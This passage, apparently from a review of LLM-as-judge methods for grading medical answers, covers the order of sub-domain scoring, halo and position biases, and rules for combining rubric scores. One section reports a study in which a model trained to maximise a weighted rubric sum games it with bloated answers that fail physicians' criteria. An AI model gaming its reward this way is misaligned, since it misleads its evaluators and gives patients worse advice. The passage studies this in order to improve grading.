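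Verdicts can be partly predicted from the criteria alone, and some of this predictability is harmless. A criterion that requires a specific drug dose is harder to meet than one that requires general advice, so it is easy to guess which one a weak model will fail. Physicians' verdicts are also partly predictable from the criterion, whose identity accounted for 15.8% of the variation in a study by Borgohain and Mariathas. Criteria that the judge marked as unmet also tended to be longer, as one would expect if long criteria contain several requirements.

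Bagaria and colleagues also tested whether the judge responded to changes in the answer. For 493 criteria, they had another model write one answer that met the criterion and one that violated it. The judge got both verdicts right for only 37.7% of the criteria and both wrong for 17.8%. The model that wrote the answers had 7 billion parameters, and although the researchers inspected its answers, some may not have met or violated the criterion as intended.

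They then kept the answer and reversed the criterion. The verdict changed as expected in 16.8% of cases for one answering model and 32.2% for the other. This result is harder to interpret because an answer can fail both a criterion and its reverse. If "suggests paracetamol" becomes "advises against paracetamol", an answer that never mentions paracetamol meets neither, so "not met" is the correct verdict both times. In most of the cases where the verdict stayed the same, it was "not met" both times.

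A much stronger judge would probably do better on both tests. Anyone can check this before relying on one by testing it on a few dozen criteria, each with one answer that clearly meets it and one that clearly doesn't. Answers B and A are such a pair for item 1 of the warfarin checklist.

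## Scoring sub-domains before the overall verdict

A common grading prompt asks the judge to score each sub-domain (a part of the answer's quality, such as safety or communication) before giving an overall verdict. The reason for this order, as for writing an explanation before a score, is that each part of a model's reply can depend only on what comes before it. A verdict given last can therefore take the sub-domain scores into account. If the verdict comes first, the model may choose sub-domain scores that justify it.

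Take answer A from the warfarin example, the friendly reply that wrongly approves of ibuprofen. A judge that scores the four fixed criteria first might produce this:

| Step | Judge's note | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Says ibuprofen is fine with warfarin. This is false, because the combination can cause serious bleeding. | 1 out of 5 |
| Safety | A patient who followed this advice could come to serious harm. | 1 out of 5 |
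| Completeness | Names warning signs but no safer painkiller. | 2 out of 5 |
| Communication | Clear and sympathetic. | 5 out of 5 |
| Overall verdict | Unacceptable, because the main advice is dangerous. | Fail |

A judge that gives its verdict first might start with "a caring, practical answer, 4 out of 5" because the reply reads well. It would then have to choose accuracy and safety scores that fit a 4, and might describe the false sentence as a missing caveat. Both example outputs are invented, and a good judge could catch the error whether it scored the sub-domains or the overall answer first.

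Scoring sub-domains first also narrows each judgment, so the judge has less to weigh at once. A fault in one sub-domain stays visible in the output even if the overall verdict is too generous. Good style may also be less likely to raise every score when the judge has to assess accuracy separately.

But the same dependence can spread an error. If the judge misses the interaction and gives answer A a 5 for accuracy, it will probably give a high score for safety too. Scoring sub-domains before the verdict makes a hasty first impression less likely to decide it, but gives more influence to whichever sub-domain is scored first.

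### Tests of the order

*Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation* (2023) applies the argument outside medicine, to rating how true a statement is from 0 to 100. Its researchers wrote two prompts. One asked the model for a score and then an explanation. The other asked for a thorough analysis first and told the model not to begin its reply with a number. The researchers' intuition was that a model that had already given a score would write an explanation to match it.

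Whether a model writes its reasons before or after its score changes the score. In *LLM as a Scorer* (2024), models graded 25 sets of dialogues with known problems, such as repetition or contradictions, ten times each. In one output format, GPT-4's mean score was 5.34 when it wrote its reasons first and 3.26 when it wrote the score first. The reasons were similar in both cases, so a reader who saw only the reasons might not notice the two-point difference. The experiment doesn't show which score was more accurate.

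The order of the output is what matters, and it can differ from the order of the instructions. A dialogue-grading prompt in *BoRP* (2026) tells the judge to formulate a rationale and then assign a score "based on that rationale". But the prompt requires a single line of output with the score first and forbids any other text, so the judge has to print the score before writing any of the rationale.

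Many current models write a long private chain of reasoning before the visible reply, so a verdict at the top of the reply may still come after an analysis. The order of sub-domain scores and verdict in the reply therefore probably matters less for these models than it did for GPT-4.

These experiments also concern explanations, not sub-domain scores. A direct test would have one judge grade the same medical answers twice, giving the overall verdict once before the sub-domain scores and once after, and compare both sets of verdicts with clinicians'. Such studies are hard to find, so the case for putting the verdict last in medical grading currently rests on the mechanism and on evidence from other tasks.

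### One overall score or several smaller ones

*Prosa* (Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on whether to split the judgment at all. Three judges graded 16 models on 1,000 real chats in Brazilian Portuguese, which covered many topics and were not specifically medical. In one condition, the judge read a checklist as guidance and returned a single score from 1 to 10. In the other, it answered yes or no to every checklist item in one call, and a program calculated the share of items each model met.

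The two judges that differed most gave the same rank to 7 of the 16 models when they used single scores, and to 14 when they used yes-or-no items. After the researchers removed 35% of the items as uninformative or unreliable, all three judges agreed on all 16 ranks.

The figure of 14 is more convincing than the 16. The filters used the same judges' verdicts on the same 16 models, and one filter removed items that the two best models failed and the worst model passed, all of which would tend to make the rankings agree. The single scores also agreed more closely than "7 of 16" suggests. The average rank correlation between judges was already 0.986, so most of the disagreement must have been between models of nearly equal quality. The study measured whether the judges agreed with each other, not whether they were right.

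*OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested how often judges chose the answer known to be preferred from a pair, again mostly outside medicine. A judge that chose directly was right 64.9% of the time on average across ten test sets. A judge that used a rubric written by another model and analysed the answers item by item before choosing averaged 71.3%.

Most of that gain came from two of the ten sets. Accuracy rose from 13.2% to 42.5% on a test of following precise instructions, and from 63.4% to 79.6% on a test of staying on topic. The other eight gained only about 2 points on average, and accuracy on a set of ordinary chats fell from 89.6% to 79.6%. Going through a list seems to help most when the answer has to meet explicit requirements. However, the direct judge had no rubric, so going through a list may not account for all of the difference.

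In essay grading, however, *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) reports that models agreed with human raters better on a single overall score than on separate trait scores. This suggests that sub-domain scores may be less reliable than the verdict they support, which matters if a hospital plans to report them individually. It doesn't show that scoring the traits first makes the overall score worse. Short keyword prompts generally worked better for trait scores, while longer descriptions often worked better for the overall score, so a rubric that works well for one may need rewriting for the other.

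### The halo effect

Raters often let a general impression of something influence their scores for its individual qualities. Psychologists call this the halo effect, and Edward Thorndike described it in human ratings in 1920. In medical grading, a warm and fluent answer may get a higher accuracy score than it deserves.

The halo effect is difficult to measure because scores for different qualities should correlate somewhat anyway. A strong model tends to write answers that are both more accurate and clearer than a weak model's, so even a perfect judge's accuracy and communication scores would correlate.

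*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a preregistered study of essay scoring, used a statistical model to predict each score, subtracted the prediction from the actual score, and checked whether these residuals were still correlated between traits. The raw correlations between traits ranged from 0.48 to 0.79, but the residual correlations averaged only 0.26 across twelve judges, with a range of 0.15 to 0.49. Much of what looks like a halo effect in the raw scores is therefore real similarity between the traits.

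Trained human raters had a stronger halo effect than most of the models. When judges and humans scored the same traits on the same two sets of essays, the results were:

| Essays | Median judge | First human rater | Second human rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.59 |

On both sets, at least one of the two human raters showed a halo effect as strong as any judge's. An earlier comparison in the same study had suggested that the human raters on set 7 showed almost none. That result reversed once the judges scored the same traits as the humans and one statistical model covered both, so these figures depend heavily on the method.

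Results could differ for medical answers, because accuracy and warmth have less in common than essay traits such as organisation and style, and because the model may have too little medical knowledge to detect a false statement that is fluently written. Researchers could test whether a warmer tone raises accuracy scores by rewriting the same answers in that tone, without changing the facts, and scoring them again.

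### One call, several calls or several judges

The cheapest design puts all the criteria in one call, so the model reads the question and answer once and returns every score. A single call also allows rules that connect the criteria, such as skipping the completeness score if the answer is a refusal. Malaquias Junior and colleagues chose this design partly to save money. Their filtered benchmark has 981 questions and 8,408 items, so scoring each item separately would have taken more than eight times as many calls per model.

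The second design makes a separate call for each criterion. The accuracy score can't influence the safety score because the model isn't given the accuracy score when it grades safety. A program or a final call can then combine the scores. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses separate calls for its main runs, citing earlier work that recommends them to avoid halo effects.

Separate calls prevent earlier scores from influencing later ones, but the judge still reads the whole answer each time. Answer A's sympathetic opening could therefore raise its accuracy score even when the judge is asked only about accuracy. Separate calls also remove useful information, because a judge that has just identified the false claim about ibuprofen can more easily recognize that the answer is unsafe.

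The third design trains a specialised judge for each sub-domain. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Divide-and-Conquer for Fine-Grained Alignment in LLM-Based Medical Evaluation*, did this with a system called HDCEval. (They are a different group from the Zheng and colleagues who tested GPT-4 as a judge in 2023.) They built it as follows:

1. With doctors, they divided answer quality into three aspects: relevance to the patient's question, correctness of the medical knowledge, and expression. Each aspect has three or four sub-aspects, scored from 0 to 5.
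2. Four medical models answered questions from existing medical datasets. The researchers labelled 13,452 samples according to the guidelines, with help from AI. They set aside 2,994 for testing, and doctors labelled those.
3. They made bad evaluations out of good ones. They swapped the scores of two answers, shifted the scores, exchanged the written reasons, or removed reference information that a human had supplied.
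4. They trained a model for each aspect to prefer the good evaluations to the bad ones, with special markers in the training data to indicate the aspect. The starting point was MedLlama2, a medical model with 7 billion parameters, and they trained only its last eight layers.
5. When grading, each specialist works through its own sub-aspects and writes an analysis before each score.

Step 4 uses a form of preference optimisation. For each pair of evaluations, training reduces this loss:

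loss = −log σ(β log[p(good) / p₀(good)] − β log[p(bad) / p₀(bad)])

Here p is the probability that the model in training assigns to an evaluation, p₀ is the probability under a fixed reference model, and β controls how strongly differences between p and p₀ count. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. When training starts, p equals p₀, so σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the good evaluation and halves that of the bad one, then with β at 1, σ rises to 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.22.

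The main test was whether each judge ranked two answers in the same order as the doctors did. These are simple averages over five kinds of medical task, including clinical reasoning and report summaries:

| Judge | Relevance | Correctness | Expression |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedLlama2, without this training | 59.0% | 51.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-4 | 77.5% | 67.1% | 68.6% |
| HDCEval | 80.5% | 72.7% | 72.9% |

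HDCEval's improvement is large for a small model. It beat GPT-4 in 11 of the 15 combinations of task and aspect, tied in one and lost in three. In a blind comparison, doctors liked its evaluations about as much as GPT-4's.

But the study doesn't show that specialisation caused the improvement, because Zheng, Zhang and colleagues didn't report results for a single model trained on the same data for all three aspects. They did test the effect of removing parts of the training. In their table, average accuracy fell from 75.1% to 72.0% without the special markers and to 73.1% without the preference data, but their text gives drops of 3.75% and 0.5%. HDCEval also returns separate scores with no overall verdict, so it provides no evidence on whether the verdict should come last. Since GPT-4 is several generations old, a current general model with a good prompt might well do better than all three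 specialists.

### Four medical protocols

Published grading protocols differ in what they have the judge do first. Some begin by checking whether there is anything to grade. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MIRA*, tested whether models give less information to people who phrase a question in simpler language. They rewrote 60 low-risk health questions into 4,320 prompts in English and Chinese. The judge, GPT-5.4-mini, scored each answer from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) in a fixed order:

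1. Deflection, or how far the answer avoids the question. If it refuses completely and offers no medical content, the judge marks the next two scores as not applicable.
2. Disclaimers, and separately the loss of medical substance through simplification.
3. Completeness and actionability (whether the patient gets concrete next steps), using a checklist for that question.

A program then looks for combinations of scores, such as a serious loss of substance together with poor completeness. Two medically trained annotators assessed factual accuracy by hand in a sample of 230 answers.

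The order and its skip rule keep the same fault from counting twice. Without the rule, a refusal could also get a bad score for simplification. The instructions also separate accuracy from completeness, so missing information lowers only the completeness score. To tell deflection from excessive disclaimers, the judge checks whether the answer would still help the patient decide if every "consult your doctor" were deleted.

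On the sample of 230, the judge's scores exactly matched the human annotators' in 82% of cases for loss of substance, 83% for completeness and 73% for actionability. Nearly all the other scores differed by one point. Agreement on deflection was 100%, but that means little because the models almost never deflected (their mean scores were between 1.000 and 1.002). The first step was therefore barely tested, and the study can't show whether the fixed order improved the scores. All 230 answers were also factually accurate, so the protocol hasn't been tested on an answer like A.

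A second protocol has the judge check facts before scoring. In *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance*, Kim, Lee and Cheon (2026) compared two versions of their company's chatbot on 120 Korean questions about invented health records. One version used a single specialised agent for each question and the other could use several. The judge decided which of seven sub-domains applied to the answer, compared the answer's values with the record, wrote down the results, and then gave scores from 0 to 2. It separately flagged critical failures, such as calling an abnormal value normal.

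Kim and colleagues state that scoring the sub-domains first prevents the judge from justifying its scores after the fact. This seems plausible, but they didn't compare it with another order. Two of their judges, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, agreed well on numerical accuracy (a kappa of 0.83), where they could check each value against the record. They agreed less on usefulness (0.46). Numerical accuracy is probably easier to grade in any order, so the difference may reflect the criteria more than the order.

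The judge models differed even on the first step, which was deciding whether a criterion applied. Solar Pro 4 scored usefulness for both answers to 117 of the 120 questions, while GPT-6 Sol did so for only 54. If judges can mark a criterion as not applicable, their averages may cover quite different sets of answers.

The same study shows why separate scores are worth keeping, since someone who saw only the overall score might have concluded that the version with several agents was safer. That version got a higher overall score from the main judge, 1.80 against 1.70 out of 2, mainly because its answers were more useful, more consistent and covered more of the question. Medical safety didn't improve, and the number of answers with a critical failure was nearly the same (16 against 18). Some errors became more common. The chatbot misclassified a result as normal or abnormal seven times instead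 of three, and got the direction of a trend wrong four times instead of never.

A third approach replaces scores with a few connected yes-or-no labels. Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Medmarks*, a suite of 30 medical benchmarks, use this for open-ended exam questions. The judge receives a reference answer, writes a brief analysis of all four dimensions, and then labels each one true or false:

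- the answer makes the same main claim as the reference;
- it includes the details needed to match the reference;
- it adds substantial claims that go beyond the question;
- it contains a critical error, meaning a clearly false claim or unsafe advice.

If the first label is false, the second must be false too. A missing detail doesn't count as a critical error, but incorrect added information can count as both an addition and an error. If the reference advised against ibuprofen, answer A would get "false" for the first two labels and "true" for critical error, however kind it sounded. The fourth label would also apply to a dangerous dose of paracetamol, which the warfarin checklist would not cover.

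Of the four protocols, only the one from Liu and colleagues has the model itself write an overall verdict at the end. Their medical prompt asks the model to compare two answers. The model first identifies the rubric's most important objective criterion, which they call the gatekeeper. It then goes through every criterion for each answer, writes a justification and names the winner.

The prompt's examples of gatekeepers are word limits, output formats, and required or forbidden content, not safety checks. If the warfarin patient had asked for a reply of under 50 words, the judge might have chosen that limit as the gatekeeper, and both answers would have passed. A medical version should probably specify the gatekeeper in advance, for example "does not recommend a dangerous drug combination". Unlike Liu and colleagues' general prompt, the medical prompt doesn't ask the judge to explain its choice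 of gatekeeper or to cite evidence from the answers for each criterion, though both are arguably more important in medicine than elsewhere.

### The order of the rubric itself

The layout of a rubric can influence a judge even when the judge gives its overall verdict last. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of the order of the levels on a scale and the order of the criteria in a list. They used six open-weight judges from the GPT-OSS, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 3 families, and four non-medical datasets of chatbot answers, stories and news summaries.

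#### The order of the score levels

A five-point rubric normally lists its levels from 1 to 5, and the judge picks the description that fits best. This resembles a multiple-choice question, so a model might favour an option because of its place in the list. If the levels always appear in the same order, there is no way to tell whether a judge often picks the fourth option because of its position or because the answers deserve a 4.

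Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues separated the effect of a score's position in the list from the effect of the score itself by rotating the list. They used five forward orders (1-2-3-4-5, 2-3-4-5-1 and so on) and five backward ones (5-4-3-2-1, 4-3-2-1-5 and so on), so each score appears exactly twice in each position. A judge that always gave a text a 4, wherever the 4 appeared, would therefore choose each position 20% of the time, and any consistent departure from 20% must come from the position.

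The direction of the bias depended on the model. On the news summaries, the judges chose the first and last positions this often:

| Judge | First position | Last position |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 27.8% | 16.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.3% | 21.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 11.5% | 31.4% |

If the levels are listed from 1 to 5, Gemma's bias would tend to raise scores and GPT-OSS-20B's would tend to lower them. Listing them from 5 to 1 would reverse both effects.

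The bias remained even though the judges wrote feedback before choosing a score. Telling them to ignore the order made almost no difference. Adding examples for the two ends of the scale reduced the preference for particular positions by about a third, more than any other change to the wording. More reasoning didn't reliably help in the two models that supported it. For five of the six judges, the bias was weakest with three or five levels and stronger with two or nine. Yes-or-no grading may therefore be more prone to this bias, although the two-level scale in this test was a shortened five-point scale, not a checklist.

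#### How often the winner changes

Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues ranked four competing answers to each prompt in three of the datasets, once using scores given with the levels in the usual order and once using the average score over all ten orders. The top answer changed for 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and the dataset. GPT-OSS-120B had almost no overall preference for a position, but its top answer still changed for 21% to 38% of prompts. Small shifts in individual scores can change which answer ranks first without adding up to a consistent bias.

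Some of these changes probably only break ties. In the usual order, the judge gives whole-number scores and nearly always repeats them, so two good answers may both get a 4. Averaged over ten orders, they might get 4.1 and 3.9. The winner can then change even though neither answer had clearly scored higher. Still, how easily the choice can change matters to anyone who uses such a judge to pick the best answer.

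#### The order of the criteria

The second experiment had the judge score all the criteria in one call and varied their order in the list. It covered six criteria for the stories and four for the news summaries. Position had a statistically significant effect in 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion. The difference between a criterion's best and worst positions averaged 0.21 to 0.53 points on the five-point scale, depending on the judge and the dataset, and the largest difference was 0.80 points.

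Qwen3.5-9B, for example, scored stories 0.52 points above its usual average for engagement when that criterion came first, and 0.25 points below it when the criterion came fourth. A similar shift in a medical rubric could move a safety score from just above a pass mark to just below it. The judges in this experiment gave scores without explanations. Requiring evidence for each criterion might make the scores more stable, but that remains to be tested.

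#### Why about three orders are enough

The remedy is to grade the same answer with the rubric in several orders and average the scores. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues measured how much this improved the correlation with human ratings when they varied the order of the levels. Three orders gave 70% of the improvement that ten balanced orders gave, and five gave 87%. Repeating the usual order ten times gave only 8%, because the judge gave nearly the same score each time.

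Most of this follows from how averaging works. If each order adds its own independent error, averaging over three orders removes two-thirds of the error variance, and averaging over ten removes nine-tenths. Three orders should therefore give about 0.67 / 0.90 = 74% of the benefit of ten, and five should give 0.80 / 0.90 = 89%. The measured figures are close to both. Random orders worked about as well as balanced ones, so the orders don't need to be perfectly balanced.

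Averaging over ten orders has a modest benefit. It clearly improved the correlation with human ratings in 8 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset, by at most 0.083, and never clearly reduced it. The judges with the strongest bias gained the most. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues didn't test the latest closed models, which may be more stable.

In a medical prompt, the criteria and the levels can both be shuffled while the overall verdict stays last. In a protocol like MIRA's, the skip rule requires the deflection score to come first, but the later criteria can still be shuffled. If the judge scores each criterion in a separate call, only the levels need shuffling, but four criteria in three orders each take twelve calls per answer, compared with three when the judge scores all four together.

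## Combining sub-domain scores

Someone has to choose a rule for combining sub-domain scores before using them to decide which answer is better, or whether either is good enough for a patient. The choice of rule can reverse the result.

Suppose a judge more lenient than the one in the last section grades the two warfarin answers. It treats A's approval of ibuprofen as one false statement among several true ones, so A still gets 3 out of 5 for accuracy.

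| | Accuracy | Safety | Completeness | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 3 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Answer B | 4 | 5 | 2 | 2 |

The result depends on the rule:

| Rule | Answer A | Answer B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 3.50 | 3.25 | A wins |
| Weighted mean, with weights of 2, 3, 1 and 1 | 2.71 | 3.86 | B wins |
| Lowest score | 1 | 2 | B wins |
| Safety must reach 3 | fail | pass | only B passes |
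| Every score must reach 3 | fail | fail | neither passes |
| The mean must reach 3.5 | pass | fail | only A passes |

The weighted mean multiplies each score by its weight and divides the total by the sum of the weights. For A, that is (2 × 3 + 3 × 1 + 1 × 5 + 1 × 5) / 7 = 2.71.

A plain mean gives every criterion equal weight. MedHELM, a suite of medical benchmarks, uses the mean of nine ratings for each answer. A leads on the mean, but B wins if safety has more than 1.25 times the weight of each other criterion. The number of criteria also affects the comparison. If the rubric split clarity into clarity and empathy, and A scored 5 and B scored 2 on both, A's lead would grow from 0.25 to 0.80 points without any change to the answers.

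### Weighted checklists

The usual score for a checklist is a weighted sum:

score = Σ wᵢsᵢ

Here sᵢ is 1 if the answer meets criterion i and 0 if it doesn't, and wᵢ is the number of points for that criterion, which is negative for harmful content. Chen and colleagues use this raw sum to compare two answers to the same question. HealthBench's normalised version, used for the neck-pain example earlier, makes scores on different questions comparable:

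normalised score = Σ wᵢsᵢ / (sum of the positive weights)

In the version that *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) sets out, a program then changes any negative result to 0.

Suppose the five warfarin items carry 10, 6, 5, 4 and −10 points. Answer A names a sign of bleeding but also approves of ibuprofen, so it gets (4 − 10) / 25 = −24%, which becomes 0. Answer B gets (10 + 6 + 5) / 25 = 84%. A refusal to answer would also get 0, so the final scores don't distinguish a dangerous answer from a useless one. *PRBench* averages the scores across questions before setting negative values to 0, so a harmful answer can still lower a model's average.

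The formula also fails for a sub-domain that contains only faults, because the positive weights add up to zero. For sub-domain results, *PRBench* instead measures where a score lies between the worst and best possible totals. On the warfarin checklist these totals are −10 and 25, so A gets 4/35 = 11%, the refusal gets 10/35 = 29% and B gets 31/35 = 89%.

Some rubrics give partial credit. In *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026), the criteria in a sub-domain share 100 points equally. In some sub-domains, an answer gets the full share for meeting a criterion, half for partly meeting it and nothing for omitting it, and loses half a share for an error. One answer met one of seven criteria, partly met three and omitted three, so it scored (100/7) × (1 + 1.5) = 35.71. With seven criteria, an error scores only 7.14 points lower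 than an omission, however dangerous the error is.

### Who chooses the weights

Deciding how much clarity to give up for a point of safety is a value judgment, and clinicians may reasonably make it differently for an emergency line and for a patient leaflet. Medical evidence can't determine the answer, even when it establishes how likely ibuprofen is to cause bleeding in someone on warfarin.

Experts can at least judge the importance of each criterion consistently. In *PRBench*, lawyers and finance professionals assign each criterion one of six levels, from "critically important" to "critically detrimental", then choose a number within that level's range. A critically important criterion gets 8 to 10 points, and an optional detail gets 1 to 3.

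Other projects use a model to set the weights. Chen and colleagues' system assigns them according to clinical severity. In *MedProbeBench* (2026), a benchmark based on medical guidelines, the judge weights four dimensions for each task, and a program averages the weights over several attempts. Averaging makes the weights more stable, but a clinician may still weight the dimensions differently.

Exact weights aren't always necessary. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, propose stating a range of acceptable weights and naming a winner only if the same answer wins throughout the range. For example, answer B might lead answer A by 1 point on accuracy and 4 on safety, but trail by 3 on each of the other two criteria. If each criterion can carry between 20% and 40% of the weight, B's weighted score ranges from 0.8 below A's to 0.6 above it, so the rubric doesn't determine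 a winner. But if clinicians agree only that safety should carry at least half the weight, B wins by at least 0.5 however they divide the rest.

Weights can also be fitted to experts' decisions. The experts choose between whole answers, and a program looks for weights that reproduce their choices. Pan and colleagues tried a version of this on general chatbot answers, using up to four past choices from each of 80 raters. They compared it with a stricter rule that named a winner only when one answer was at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. The fitted weights named a winner in another 110 of the 4,847 comparisons. Raters had expressed a preference in 106 of these, and the weights picked the other answer in 16 (15.1%). The stricter rule's disagreement rate was only 0.7%. Four choices per person is very little data, but the result suggests that fitted weights need checking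 on comparisons where the criteria favor different answers.

Errors in the criterion scores may matter more than the formula used to combine them. When Pan and colleagues used each rater's own criterion scores, the strict rule contradicted that rater's overall preference in 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons. When they substituted the average scores of three other raters, the rate rose to 28.8%. The first figure may be too low, since raters who already prefer an answer may adjust their criterion scores to match. Even so, a correctly applied formula can give a different verdict from a particular clinician's.

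### When small points outweigh a serious fault

In any weighted sum, points earned elsewhere can offset a serious fault. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measured this by editing a model's answers to 300 clinical cases and rescoring them. Naming an extra checklist item without discussing it raised the score by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

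The researchers then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to maximise the weighted sum. Its score on HealthBench's question-specific criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on a separate set of physician-written criteria, such as whether an emergency referral is clear, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model answered the message "My baby has a fever" with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physician-written criteria for that case.

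Changing the weights didn't help (25.3), and neither did halving the maximum length of the answers (27.1). What did help was grouping the criteria, with their wording unchanged, so that a group earned its points only if the answer satisfied every criterion in it. This raised the score on the physicians' criteria to 34.9. The formula is:

grouped score = (total weight of the groups fully satisfied) / (total weight of all groups)

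A group's weight is the sum of the weights of its criteria, ignoring minus signs. An answer satisfies a negative criterion by avoiding the fault. In the warfarin checklist, items 1, 2 and 5 could form a group about the drug interaction, worth 26 points, and items 3 and 4 a group about what to do next, worth 9. Answer A would fail both groups and score 0. Answer B would score 26/35 = 74%. It would get no credit for suggesting paracetamol because it omits the signs of bleeding, which belong to the same group, so grouping can also hide something useful in an answer.

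The judge can instead read the whole checklist and give one score, which *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) calls implicit aggregation. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, this method scored 36.7, about the same as grouping. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) found a similar trade-off in training a medical model. Training with a weighted sum gave a higher score on HealthBench Professional than training with a single overall score (68.3 against 64.1), but the answers were about twice as long. The weighted sum did worse once scores were adjusted for length (44.6 against 53.5).

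These results come from training, which pushes a model to exploit a scoring rule much harder than ordinary grading does. Model judges also did the scoring. Under every alternative rule in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the trained model still ended up well below its original 54.1 on the physicians' criteria. The editing experiment involved no training, so it is more relevant to ordinary grading, and it suggests that a weighted sum may barely fall when an answer loses its main advice.

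### A grade that requires every condition

Munnangi and Savage (2026), in *THREADMED-QA*, use a stricter rule. Their benchmark has 2,437 conversations from a Reddit forum where verified physicians answer patients' questions. GPT-4o compares each model's answer with the physician's and gives one of three grades:

- 1.0 if the answer meets all five conditions: the explanation matches the physician's, the next steps match, any safety warnings the physician gave are present, nothing is factually wrong, and the level of urgency is the same;
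- 0.5 if it contains no false medical information but has one of four problems: a missing warning, a missing key recommendation, too much reassurance, or advice too general to act on;
- 0 if it has any serious fault, such as a factual error that could harm the patient or a dangerous lack of urgency.

Answer A would get 0, however sympathetic it was. Answer B would get 0.5 if the physician's reply mentioned signs of bleeding, and might get 1.0 otherwise. The grade therefore depends on what a physician included in a forum reply, and those replies averaged only 62 words.

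The levels also don't cover every answer. One that omits both a warning and a key recommendation has too many problems for a 0.5, but may have none of the faults that call for a 0. The judge has to score such an answer without a level that fits, and Munnangi and Savage haven't yet checked the judge's grades against physicians' ratings.

Averaging the three grades hides the difference the rule was meant to capture. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o had nearly the same mean, 54.4 and 53.4 out of 100, but 19.2% of Claude Haiku's answers got a 0, compared with 11.7% of GPT-4o's. More of Claude Haiku's answers were also fully correct (28.1% against 18.6%), which offset the zeros in its mean. Someone choosing a model for patients would probably want to know both the share of zeros and the share of fully correct answers.

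### Cut-offs for a usable answer

*LLMEval-Med* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 2,996 mostly Chinese medical questions, uses a cut-off to decide which answers are usable. GPT-4o scores each answer out of 5, and a 4 or 5 counts as usable. The cut-off is partly a safety rule, because under the scoring instructions an answer can get a 4 without meeting the secondary requirements but not if it poses a medical safety risk. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, gave usable answers 64.2% of the time, but that figure doesn't show how many of its other answers were dangerous and how many were only incomplete.

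For tasks that involve writing longer medical texts, the judge agreed with people less often, so Zhang and colleagues relied on human ratings. In a sample of three models, most of the disagreements were texts that the judge had called usable and people had rejected. The human raters gave separate scores for following instructions, correctness, effectiveness and readability, which a formula combined as follows:

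| Overall score | Instructions and correctness | Effectiveness and readability |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | both 5 | both 5 |
| 6 | both 5 | both at least 4 |
| 5 | both 5, or both at least 4 | both at least 3, or both at least 4 |
| 4 | both at least 4 | both at least 3 |
| 3 | both at least 3 | both at least 2 |
| 2 | any other combination | any other combination |

(In the row for 5, the first options go together, and so do the second options.) Any score of 1 reduces the overall score to 1, and any 0 reduces it to 0. Safety is a separate yes-or-no rating, and a "no" makes the text unusable whatever its other scores.

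Zhang and colleagues say the overall score comes from statistical fitting, but their formula is a set of steps without fitted weights. They also define "usable" in one place as an overall score of 5 and in another as a 4 or 5 on every dimension. A text with 5 for instructions and correctness but 3 for effectiveness and readability passes only under the first definition. Both warfarin answers would probably fail under either definition, A for safety and B for being incomplete and unclear.

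*ClinConsensus* combines a cut-off with a sliding scale. Each case has 30 yes-or-no criteria with equal weights, and an answer must meet at least k of them to get any credit. The researchers call the result the Clinician-Anchored Coverage Score, or CACS. If an answer meets s of N criteria, its score is:

CACS = max(0, s − k + 1) / (N − k + 1)

With k = 10 and N = 30, the score is (s − 9) / 21 for any answer that reaches the cut-off. Meeting nine criteria gives a score of 0, ten gives 4.8%, fifteen gives 28.6% and all thirty gives 100%.

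To choose k, the researchers had physicians write answers to 285 cases and other physicians grade them. The answers met 10.19 criteria on average, so the researchers set k to 10. But the median was 9, so at least half of the physicians' answers would have scored 0. Those physicians probably wrote briefly and left much implicit. A threshold of 10 therefore reflects how much physicians write down and is a poor guide to what is safe.

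The best model, GPT-5.2, met 52.1% of the criteria but had a CACS of only 32.9%. The researchers attribute such gaps to answers that earn scattered points without reaching the cut-off, but most of the gap comes from the formula. If every answer met 52.1% of the criteria, or 15.63 out of 30, all of them would reach the cut-off and the CACS would still be (15.63 − 9) / 21 = 32%. The CACS ranked all 11 models in the same order as the percentage of criteria met.

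The researchers acknowledge that weighting the criteria equally is another limitation. The rule only counts how many criteria an answer meets, so an answer can meet ten and still miss the most important one. The models met 60.2% of the general criteria that recur across many cases, such as disclaimers and clear communication, but only 38.8% of those about a case's specific clinical content.

### When the verdict contradicts the scores

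The judge can also give the overall verdict itself after scoring the sub-domains. The verdict can then reflect a fault that no criterion covers, but the reader can't see how much each score counted. Some grading prompts allow a final ranking that departs from the rubric scores.

A regression can test how well the sub-domain scores predict the verdicts. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) describes such a test, which reports R², the share of the variation in verdicts that the scores explain. Outside medicine, R² ranged from 0.10 for DeepSeek-R1-32B to 0.74 for GPT-4o-mini. A low R² could mean that the verdicts are erratic or that they depend on something missing from the rubric. A judge that always put clarity ahead of safety could have an R² close to 1, so a high value doesn't prove good judgment.

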